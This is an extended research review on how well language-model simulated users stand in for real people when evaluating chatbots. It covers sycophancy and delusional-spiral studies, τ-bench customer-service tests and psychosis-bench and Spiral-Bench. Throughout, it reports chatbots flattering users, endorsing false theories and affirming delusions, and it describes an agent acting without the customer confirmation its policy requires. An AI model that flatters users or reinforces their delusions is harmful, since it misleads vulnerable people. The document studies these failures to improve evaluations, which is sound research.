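Real users reacted mostly to whether the chatbot agreed with them, while Luna, the simulated user, reacted mostly to whether the chatbot was right, even when that meant disputing the claim Luna was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross the event horizon. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna objected that the infinite time is only an artefact of the coordinate system. In a sample of 20 conversations where Luna had disputed the chatbot's endorsement of a claim, Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10, and no real user did.

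The last row of the table describes the situation in a delusional spiral, where a chatbot endorses a false theory. If Luna played Allan Brooks, it might well refute Chronoarithmics within a few turns. The target model would then look safer than it is, because the simulated user had done its fact-checking. Brooks himself kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks. Huang's definition would count many of these as pushback, but they still left ChatGPT to judge whether the theory was true.

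The size of the error also depends on the chatbot. Luna's rate is close to the real one (21.1% against 19.3%) when a careful chatbot correctly challenges the theory, but nearly five times too high when the chatbot is flattering. A model swap with this simulator would therefore tend to understate the difference between the two chatbots. However, these rates are for ordinary WildChat users, and someone two weeks into a spiral might resist a correct challenge much more often than 19.3% of the time.

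The simulators with better stance gaps also have this problem. GPT-6.1-Sol pushed back 18% of the time when the chatbot endorsed a correct claim and 51% of the time when it endorsed an incorrect one. Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more when the chatbot was wrong. These simulators respond to both stance and correctness, so a D near zero doesn't prove that a simulator can play a believer.

### Two attempted fixes

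Huang first tried giving Luna, before each message, three replies that real users had written in similar conversations where the chatbot took the same stance. A control version used three random replies. Both brought the overall rate of pushback down to about 24%, which is closer to the rate for real users, but the difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements stayed at 0–2 points. The examples seem to have taught Luna how users write, but not when they object.

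The second fix told Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. On 360 conversations, this brought the stance effect to 12 points, close to the real users' 10. Pushback after endorsements of incorrect claims fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, which is still far too high. After incorrect challenges, the rate hardly changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. If the prompt had limited what Luna could draw on, both rates should have fallen. The instruction named the reaction that Huang was measuring, so Luna may just have been following it.

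### How far to trust the stance gap

The chatbot's stance was not randomly assigned in these conversations, so the users it challenged may differ from those it agreed with. Huang also used different search methods to find the two sets of replies, which differ in topic, date and position in the conversation. In the largest batch found by a single method, Luna's D shrinks to −0.08, with an interval that just reaches zero.

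The challenges were also unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users pushed back only 8–10% of the time, about as often as after the selected endorsements. The sample is small, but real users may react little to a chatbot's milder disagreements, which would leave little for a simulator to reproduce.

The judge was GPT-6.1-Sol, which is also one of the simulators and belongs to Luna's family, and no people labelled the messages for this study. Replacing the judge with Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 conversations again gave a negative D, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave +0.02. The split by correctness was not planned in advance, and two judge models agreed only moderately on what was correct. Luna's fact-checking effect is probably real, because it is large and appeared under both judges' correctness labels. The exact size of the stance gap is less certain.

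### Limiting what the simulator knows

A simulator that knows more than the user it stands in for can be expected to fact-check. *“Act Like a 5th Grader” is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) studied this excess knowledge using reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4–6. Pupils in the comparison group answered 68.7% of questions correctly. Six language models, given the same texts and questions and told to answer as a typical 10–11-year-old who may make mistakes, scored 95.6–98.5%. A prompt describing a below-average pupil did not work reliably and had little effect on one of the two models that received it.

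Balog and Bakken had more success when they withheld information from the model. The model read the text and wrote down at most four facts, then answered from those notes without access to the text. This reduced the gap between the simulated and real averages from 27–30 points to 3–13, depending on the model. Keeping random facts worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so the improvement seems to come from limiting the number of facts.

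The simulated pupils now made roughly the right number of mistakes, but often on different questions from the ones real pupils got wrong. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between two groups of real pupils, but at only 0.22–0.38 between real pupils and these simulated ones.

Withholding works for information that reaches the model through its prompt, such as the end of the log or the correct solution to a customer's problem, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, such as the physics that the bookkeeper lacks. *KnowSim* (2026) instead uses a simulator that keeps an explicit record of what its user understands and updates it during the conversation. The researcher still has to decide what the user knew at the start, which the study found hard to estimate from an open-ended conversation.

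A simulated user's denial that it knows something is weak evidence, because the same simulation produces both the denial and the behaviour under suspicion. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), simulated users who were told that they had never heard of an item denied knowing it in all 96 questions. Instead of relying on such denials, the study uses items designed so that the model can have no stored knowledge of them. A similar comparison would work for a false theory. If a simulated user goes along with praise for a claim about an invented board game but objects to praise for an equally false claim about gravity, its knowledge of physics is probably the reason.

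### A good and a bad shopping assistant

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) avoids the main weakness of Huang's data by assigning assistants at random. In the study, 897 people shopped for clothes and shoes in 4,146 conversations. The researchers randomly sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a bad one, which misread keywords, offered irrelevant fun facts and used a deliberately weakened search. People reported frustration 16% of the time with the bad assistant and 6% with the helpful one, and satisfaction 23% and 38% of the time, respectively.

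The researchers then ran a test they call counterfactual validation, which checked whether simulators that had seen only conversations with the good assistant would react to the bad one as people did. One simulator was trained on those conversations, and another looked up three similar ones before each message. Both showed more frustration with the bad assistant, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. A third simulator had only a prompt, which allowed it to leave if it became too annoyed. In a Google Research post also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe this third simulator as unnaturally polite and patient.

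The table compares each simulator with people who used the bad assistant. It gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

| | Prompt only | Looks up examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
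| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |

Real conversations clearly help, though conversation length remained unrealistic with all three. Oddly, on eight of the 11 measures, the trained simulator matched people's behaviour with the bad assistant better when its training excluded that assistant than when it included both. This suggests some caution about small differences.

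These statistics also measure how closely the simulators matched people when the assistant was bad, not how much the simulators' behaviour changed between the good and bad assistants. A simulator that was always irritable might score well. To measure effect fidelity, the researcher should subtract the behaviour with the good assistant from the behaviour with the bad one, as the stance gap does for endorsements.

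Meshi and colleagues also trained a program to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it gave all three simulators an average 0.4% chance of being human. Yet two of them had adapted fairly well to a new assistant, so a simulator can evidently react plausibly even when its wording is easy to tell from a person's.

### Realistic answers and realistic effects

The reverse can happen too. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11, such as a message about the scientific consensus. A treatment effect is how much an intervention changes the average answer. Three language models answered in place of each participant, based on a description of that person.

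The language models' answers were off by 24–26 points out of 100, nearly as accurate as those of two ordinary regression models, which were off by 23–24. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. In countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, the estimated treatment effects were hardly more accurate (the correlation between the two errors was 0.10).

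Choosing a simulator by its realism made estimates of the treatment effect less accurate. Li and Ji tried several prompts for simulating people who had received no intervention, as a researcher might before running a new experiment. The most realistic prompt, which included real answers from similar participants, increased the error in the treatment effect for eight of nine combinations of model and outcome in the full test. A prompt that had the model reason from a person's values to their likely answers reduced the error in eight of nine, but its answers weren't consistently more realistic. Similarly, the real examples in Huang's first fix improved the level of pushback but did not change the stance effect.

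Part of the error seems to come from the models overstating how much people act on their beliefs. Belief in climate change and action against it correlated at 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in the simulated data. Telling the models to weaken this link didn't reliably help. The models were small and fairly old, and they answered surveys instead of holding conversations, so errors in replays may differ in size. But the general argument still applies to replays, because evidence about the answers in each condition doesn't rule out a large error in the difference between conditions.

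*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found more encouraging results. In its experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four chatbots, and GPT-4o then repeated the experiment as a simulated twin of each person. A judge model scored messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which for a user meant excessive praise, unwarranted agreement and seeking validation. The twins were much too sycophantic, averaging 3.41 against 1.18 for people. But when the chatbot scored one point higher, the user's next message scored 0.057 points higher on average among people and twins alike, after accounting for the user's previous score.

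For relationship-seeking, or treating the chatbot as a friend, however, the corresponding slope was 0.074 for people and −0.016 for the twins, which is indistinguishable from zero. The twins were friendly from the start and stayed that way whatever the chatbot did. A simulator that passes a test on one reaction may therefore fail on a closely related one.

The chatbots also reacted differently to people and to twins. After a more sycophantic message from a person, the chatbot's next reply tended to be more sycophantic too (a slope of 0.151), but after one from a twin, it tended to be less sycophantic (−0.084). Sycophancy was therefore mutually reinforcing only with people, even though both groups reacted to the chatbot in the same way. The twins' constant flattery may have put the chatbots in a situation they rarely encounter with people. Effect fidelity in the user is therefore not enough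 to reproduce mutual escalation, and getting the level of the user's behavior badly wrong can change how the target model behaves.

### Changes of belief

In a spiral, the most important reaction is a change in what the user believes. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 391 people on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six models simulated every participant. Given the person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no consistent lean in either direction. Without it, all six failed, and demographic and personality details didn't make up for it.

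The models changed their minds more often than people but in smaller steps. Over hundreds of turns, a simulated user might gradually adopt a belief when the real person would have kept their original view. A long replay also loses the advantage of starting from a real person's view, since after the first change the simulator is building on its own simulated belief.

Experiments on conspiracy theories could show how much simulated users' beliefs should change. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which a debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a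 conversation about something else. A researcher could put simulated believers through the same conversations. If their belief fell by 50 points, using them in a replay with a more critical chatbot would greatly exaggerate how easily the spiral could have ended.

### Measuring the reaction that matters

No published experiment will match every pattern, but a researcher with enough logs can adapt Huang's method to the reaction in question.

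1. Choose one chatbot behaviour and one user reaction. For the bookkeeper, the behaviour could be calling an idea original, and the reaction could be making a bigger claim in the next message.
2. Find turns with and without the behaviour in many users' logs, as similar as possible in topic and stage of the conversation. Whoever selects them should not see the user's next message.
3. Give the simulator each conversation up to that turn, with a profile based only on what came before. Have it write the next message several times, with the option of leaving.
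4. Mix the real and simulated messages and hide their source before labelling them. Have people label a sample, and take the judge model from a different family than the simulator.
5. Calculate Δ for real and simulated users, then D with its margin of error. Repeat this separately for true and false claims.

Suppose real users make a bigger claim after 30% of the replies that praise them and 10% of the others, while simulated users do so after 45% and 40%. The effect of praise is 20 points for real users and 5 points for simulated ones, so D is −15 points. In a replay with a less flattering chatbot, the simulated user's theory would keep growing almost as fast, so the growth would wrongly seem to come from the user.

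The check should use reactions that are visible in the text, such as accepting a recommendation or repeating a claim, which are easier to recognise than satisfaction or frustration. In the shopping study, both a judge model and human readers were poor at inferring people's reported satisfaction or frustration, with rank correlations of 0.12–0.17.

This method needs a lot of data. Huang's margin of error was about 4.5 points with nearly 1,800 conversations. With 200 it would be around 13 points, enough to hide the whole gap between Luna and real users. One person's log is rarely enough, and a log like Brooks's also has little to compare ChatGPT's praise with, because ChatGPT hardly ever challenged him. Pooled logs can show how users react on average, but the bookkeeper may be more or less susceptible to praise than most.

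To see what happens over several turns, the researcher can also run the simulator live with two versions of the same chatbot, one told to praise the user's ideas and one told not to. The logs contain no human results for these versions, but a small study that randomly assigns volunteers to one or the other, on a harmless topic, would provide them.

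## Customer-service tests in which people took the simulator's place

Customer-service benchmarks make it fairly easy to replace a simulated user with a person, because every conversation starts from a written brief that a person can act out as well as a language model can. If the agent, task and scoring stay the same, a consistent change in the results must come from the customer. Two research groups have made this swap with τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built to test whether agents can serve customers while following a company's rules.

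### A hidden goal and a final database

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools that look up or change records in a database. A second language model plays the customer from a brief that the agent can't see. The customer sees the brief and the chat, but not the policy or the database. The conversation ends when the customer writes a stop marker or the agent has acted 30 times.

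A program then scores the result by checking whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent's messages contain whatever information the customer needed. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions 54.04 and 41.64. Nothing else in the conversation affects the score, so the agent would pass even if it made the return without asking her to confirm, which the policy forbids.

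This scoring requires each brief to have a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues tested each brief with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, looked for ambiguities in the conversation, and rewrote the brief until they found none.

The customer's wording still varies between runs, so they also report pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

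pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^1 is 75% and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o scored 61.2% on the retail tasks for single runs and less than 25% for eight.

Yao and colleagues treat this drop as inconsistency in the agent. But they ran the agent at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and the simulated customer at temperature 1, where it often picks others. Most differences between runs therefore probably began with the customer. A low pass^8 does show a real weakness in how the agent handles small changes in what customers say, but how low the score falls depends on how much the simulated customer varies.

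### The keyboard and the thermostat

In another task, Yusuf Rossi has received an order and wants to exchange two items for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. According to the brief, he is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to get the full list of items before it acts.

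In a run with GPT-4o as the agent, the customer opens by giving his order number and asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent later offers to exchange one item, and the customer agrees. The agent makes the exchange, which rules out a second one. The final database contains one replacement instead of two, so the run fails.

Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's mistake, which seems fair, because the agent had the policy and knew that the customer wanted more than one exchange. But the customer also had to approve. If he had answered that he wanted both items exchanged together, as his brief suggests, the same agent would probably have passed. The failure therefore depended on both the agent's carelessness and the customer's readiness to agree. In another run, the agent recommended the wrong lamp to a customer who wanted a less bright one, and the customer accepted it without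 checking.

When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs, they attributed 36 to the agent and four to typos or ambiguities in the brief. They had no category for a customer who followed a clear brief badly.

### How often the simulated customer is at fault

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised the retail and airline tasks and added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. In one task, John Smith's phone has no service because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. When the agent asks what the phone shows, the simulated customer calls a function that returns the phone's status, then tells the agent the result. The customer therefore has less to invent, and can't claim that a fix worked when the phone still has no signal.

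Annotators then looked for mistakes by the simulated customer in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both parties. They classed a mistake as critical if it made the task impossible. The third row below shows GPT-4.1's failure rate as the agent in each domain. Dividing the second row by the third gives a rough estimate of the share of failures the simulator caused.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
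|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a customer error | 47% | 40% | 16% |
| Conversations with a critical error | 13% | 12% | 6% |
| Runs the agent failed | 44% | 26% | 66% |
| Failures the simulator may have caused | 30% | 46% | 9% |

The error rates come from only 50 to 100 conversations per domain, so the last row could be quite inaccurate. Still, all these failures would count against the agent on a leaderboard, though the simulator may have caused nearly half of those in retail.

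The lower error figures for telecom don't mean that the simulated customer is more realistic, because the errors are mostly departures from the brief or the simulator's rules, and people depart from briefs too. Tools make the simulated customer more predictable, which helps in comparing agents, but a real customer might look at the wrong icon or restart the phone when asked to check the SIM card.

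Barres and colleagues also removed the customer and let the agent operate the phone itself. Success rates were lower with a customer than without one, by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of guiding a user. That difficulty probably explains much of it, but critical simulator errors, which occurred in 6% of conversations, could account for up to a third of the 18-point drop.

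Some telecom customers had personas, and agents did better with an office administrator who is comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian who gets flustered. Customers with no persona were about as difficult as the librarian, or more so. Each task had only one persona, so these comparisons are also between different tasks. A swapped-user replay would run every task with each type of customer.

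### People in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person acted out four tasks.

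Because of how they chose the tasks, simulated success averaged exactly 50%. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close, but they hide larger differences, which the researchers summarise as a calibration error:

ECE = sum over difficulty levels of w × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

where w is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, it was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded with 39.0% of people instead of 60%.

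Some of this error would arise even if the simulator were perfect. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), which would put it in the 0% group and make people appear to do better on it. Likewise, people would appear to do worse on the easiest tasks. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level. They attributed this to the new instruction, but with only five runs per task, chance probably moved some of them. Rerunning the tasks with the original prompt would have shown how many.

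Differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

| | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
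| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, it was nearly 19 points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so we can't be sure that dialect itself caused the gap.

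In the terms of the four-cell table, the 11-point gap is a user effect. The agent could still be at fault, because an agent that understands some customers less well than others would produce the same numbers. The gap doesn't show up at all with the simulated customer, whose 50% success rate is about right for one group and 11 points too high for the other.

Changing the prompt improved calibration for some groups and worsened it for others. Simulated customers prompted to be less polite were better calibrated to AAVE speakers and to participants in India and Kenya, but worse calibrated to speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenya by 8.6 points.

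### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three batches of American participants, 451 people in all, each covered every task once, and 31 language models played the same customers. To compare them, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100:

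USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- D1 covers communication style, such as politeness and length.
- D2 covers how much information the customer gives and how early.
- D3 covers questions, doubt and pushback.
- D4 covers signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- ECE is the calibration error, here as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.

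Each of the first four averages several simple measures. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the score is 100 × 2 / 30, or about 7.

The table shows people, the best simulator and three others. The figures for people come from comparing the three batches with one another.

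| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 71.2 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaction (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
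| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest overall index scores of the 31, yet its success rates were as well calibrated against people's as those from one batch of people were against another. The overall index would therefore mislead a researcher who cares mainly about how often agents succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

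The index mostly measures level fidelity. D4 counts words like "frustrated" and "unacceptable" in all the customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake, although it sounds like a measure of how customers react to errors.

In one attempt to improve the simulator, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show frustration and push back. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

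### Easy customers

The agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The researchers call this "easy mode". In one task, for example, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person wrote only a name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order and the item, and asked for the refund through PayPal. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

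The study didn't vary how cooperative the customers were, so it can't show that cooperation caused the higher success rates. That explanation is plausible, though, because agents also did better with τ-bench's retail customers after Zhu, Tan and colleagues removed the instructions to be angry or impatient.

The agent succeeded less often with four simulators trained to imitate people or fictional characters, including UserLM-8b, than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think these models struggled to follow the briefs. Some of them started talking like the agent. The agent fails more often when a customer forgets the order number, as an ordinary person might, but also when a customer forgets why they got in touch, so a lower success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

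### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Simulated customers clearly raised success in one study, but in the other they raised it on some tasks and lowered it on others.

| | Four-country study | 451-person study |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail, chosen by difficulty | 165 retail and airline |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US only) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50.0% | Mostly above 63.6%, up to 77.8% |

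Much of the disagreement comes from how the first study chose its tasks. It included as many tasks with no simulated successes as tasks with five, and where there were none, people could only do as well as the simulated customers or better. The 45.2% and 63.6% also come from different agents and tasks, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the participants.

The participants may have differed too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to check whether each person had played the role properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. This removes careless participants, but probably also some who behaved as real customers do. One author checked 51 conversations by hand and found that six of the 15 the model had rejected were acceptable.

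A cooperative customer can also raise or lower the agent's success rate. A customer who volunteers everything and agrees to everything helps the agent finish when it is on the right track, but also goes along with its mistakes, as with the keyboard and the thermostat. The average effect therefore depends on how often the agent is wrong, and cooperation might even help a strong agent and hurt a weak one. Neither study tested this, but it would be easy to run both agents with the same set of customers.

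### Customers who could really refuse

The people in both studies were playing a role. Someone told to return an air purifier will keep trying longer than a real owner who is getting bored. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents looking for a match for their adult children on a Chinese matchmaking service. The parent paid in 793 of them.

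Like Huang, Chen had a simulator write the user's next message in real conversations. Chen's simulator worked from a description of the parent. A judge model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated parents weighed up the purchase in 40.1% of their messages, and the real parents in 21.9%. In one conversation, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked the price.

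Simulated messages were 0.40 points too close to buying when the simulator stood in for non-buyers and 0.09 points too close when it stood in for buyers. After Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its messages were 0.10 points too close to buying for non-buyers and 0.19 points too far from buying for buyers, so the difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed. Chen concludes that prompting only moved the problem from one group to the other.

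Even a perfect simulator would show such a gap, so that conclusion goes too far. Suppose that after identical conversations, half the parents write "busy" and never pay, while the other half ask the price and pay. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, since nothing in the conversations shows who will pay. Its replies would look too keen compared with the non-buyers' and too reluctant compared with the buyers'. The simulator with the new instruction shows the same pattern. Its average error, weighted by the real shares of buyers and non-buyers, fell from +0.31 to about +0.02, so the instruction seems to have worked rather well on average.

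The reactions to sales tactics are stronger evidence of a fault, because they don't depend on who eventually paid.

| The agent has just | Real parents weighing up the purchase | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Made a sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |

The difference between a pitch and a neutral question is 42 points for real parents and 71 for simulated ones. Chen's agent did not choose its tactics at random, but the real and simulated parents were answering the same messages, so the comparison is fair. An agent that pitched constantly would seem to create a lot of interest, but much of that interest would be an artifact of the simulator. Chen gives these figures only for the simulator without the extra instruction allowing parents to be uninterested, so we don't know whether that instruction would fix this too.

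### Who gets the blame

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched on difficulty, and decided who had caused each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The agent was the most common cause with simulated customers, and the customer was with people. The samples are small, so the 24-point fall in the agent's share has a margin of error of about 19 points.

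If about half of the simulated conversations and 55% of the human ones failed, failures caused by the agent alone fell from roughly 24% of all conversations with the simulator to 13% with people. The agent's share of failures therefore did not fall simply because people made more mistakes of their own. People may have caught some of the agent's errors. In one of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the person kept repeating that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, had been asking about a trip from New York to Chicago, but it apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a trip from Seattle to Dallas. People's own mistakes may also have ended some conversations before the agent could make one.

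The mix of mistakes also differed. The agent left out or misstated information the customer needed in 31.4% of simulated conversations, but in 12–24% of conversations with people, depending on the group. It took unnecessary actions more often with people.

Blame also depends on who assigns it. Yao and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues both tested a GPT-4o agent serving simulated retail customers, but the first group attributed 90% of their failures to the agent and the second attributed 49%. The simulators and tasks differed somewhat, but the rules for assigning blame probably differed more. Yao and colleagues would blame the agent for the keyboard failure, whereas someone who expects customers to follow their briefs might blame the customer or both.

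The 62.2% for people needs care because participants were following a stranger's instructions, and anyone who misread them or settled for a different lamp counted as a failure. A real customer who settles for a different lamp has changed their mind, and the shop still makes a sale. Mistakes in following the brief therefore shouldn't count as evidence of how real customers cause failures.

The agent may have succeeded in some of the conversations that τ-bench failed. In the 451-person study, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of those conversations, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the ones τ-bench had passed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat this disagreement as a weakness of the automatic score. I think they are partly right, but participants couldn't see the database, so some may have left satisfied after the agent changed the wrong order.

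Researchers can settle some of these disputes with a replay, without assigning blame. In the keyboard and thermostat case, they could run the same agent many times with a customer who approves the first offer and many times with one who asks for both items together. If the agent usually fails with the first customer and passes with the second, the outcome depends on the customer's answer. They could then give the same brief to a few dozen people to see how often they approve the first offer, and so how much the agent's mistake matters in practice.

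## Simulated users in evaluations of delusional spirals

While a customer-service prompt specifies what the simulated user wants, a prompt for evaluating delusional spirals often has to specify what the user believes or how easily they come to believe things. Those beliefs or tendencies may be what the researcher wants to explain. Volunteers can't replace the simulator because, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out, leading people into long delusional episodes would be unethical.

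Researchers have replaced the live user with messages written in advance, an invented character, personas based on real people, or recorded conversations. The personas have come closest to a true user swap.

### Messages written in advance

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench. A clinician wrote its 16 scenarios, each with 12 user messages. The user starts lonely, curious or anxious, begins to see hidden connections, becomes convinced of them, and finally asks for help with something harmful. A judge model scores how far each reply confirms the delusion, from 0 for challenging it to 2 for agreeing with it or elaborating on it.

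The eight models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was worst with 1.34. Every model received the same user messages, so these differences come from the models' replies.

The benchmark also contains a small user swap. The scenarios come in pairs that tell the same story and share their first three messages. After that, one user states the delusion and the harmful intention openly, while the other only hints at them. The models confirmed the delusion more with the user who hinted (1.07 against 0.76) and urged that user to seek help about half as often. This difference of 0.31 between users is much smaller than the gap of 1.08 between the best and worst models.

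The script stays the same whatever the chatbot says. In one scenario, the user asks which tall buildings in London are open to the public, after hinting at a dangerous reason for asking. The user's last message thanks the chatbot for the information, even if the chatbot refused to give any. The user's delusion also grows regardless of the chatbot's replies, so psychosis-bench can measure how readily a chatbot goes along with a spiral, but not whether its replies would cause one.

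### A suggestible character

In Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, the simulated user responds to what the chatbot says. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the language model Kimi-K2 plays a "seeker" who is open-minded, easily influenced and quick to trust. It holds 30 conversations of 20 turns with each chatbot, some about conspiracy theories or wild ideas and some in a manic mood. GPT-5 judges every turn. Chatbots gain points for contradicting harmful statements or recommending professional help, and lose points for flattery or affirming delusions. On the resulting 0-to-100 safety scale, GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

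Claude Sonnet 4 scored below ChatGPT-4o on this test, but it had the best score on psychosis-bench, where GPT-4o confirmed delusions about four times as strongly. The two benchmarks use different judges, different scoring rules and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, so the simulated user may not be the only reason the results disagree.

But the characters suggest an explanation. The user in psychosis-bench withdraws from other people and ends up asking for help with something harmful, while the seeker is mostly excited about ideas. Sonnet 4 also did well in an informal test with nine personas who became openly psychotic over 12 messages, usually after something like a divorce or job loss. Replacing Grok 4 with Kimi-K2 as the simulator seemed to make no difference in that test. Yet some of the seeker's messages still drew wild replies from Claude when someone entered them by hand. These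 were quick checks, but they suggest that the character mattered more than the model playing it.

Sonnet 4 may therefore have responded well to signs of illness and badly to enthusiasm. The ranking of the two chatbots reverses when the simulated user changes, so neither benchmark can show which is safer in general. The seeker is probably the more relevant test for a case like Brooks's, which began with curiosity about pi. But the seeker's trust comes from its prompt, so if it ends up believing something absurd, that is little evidence of how a real person would have reacted.

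### The app and the API

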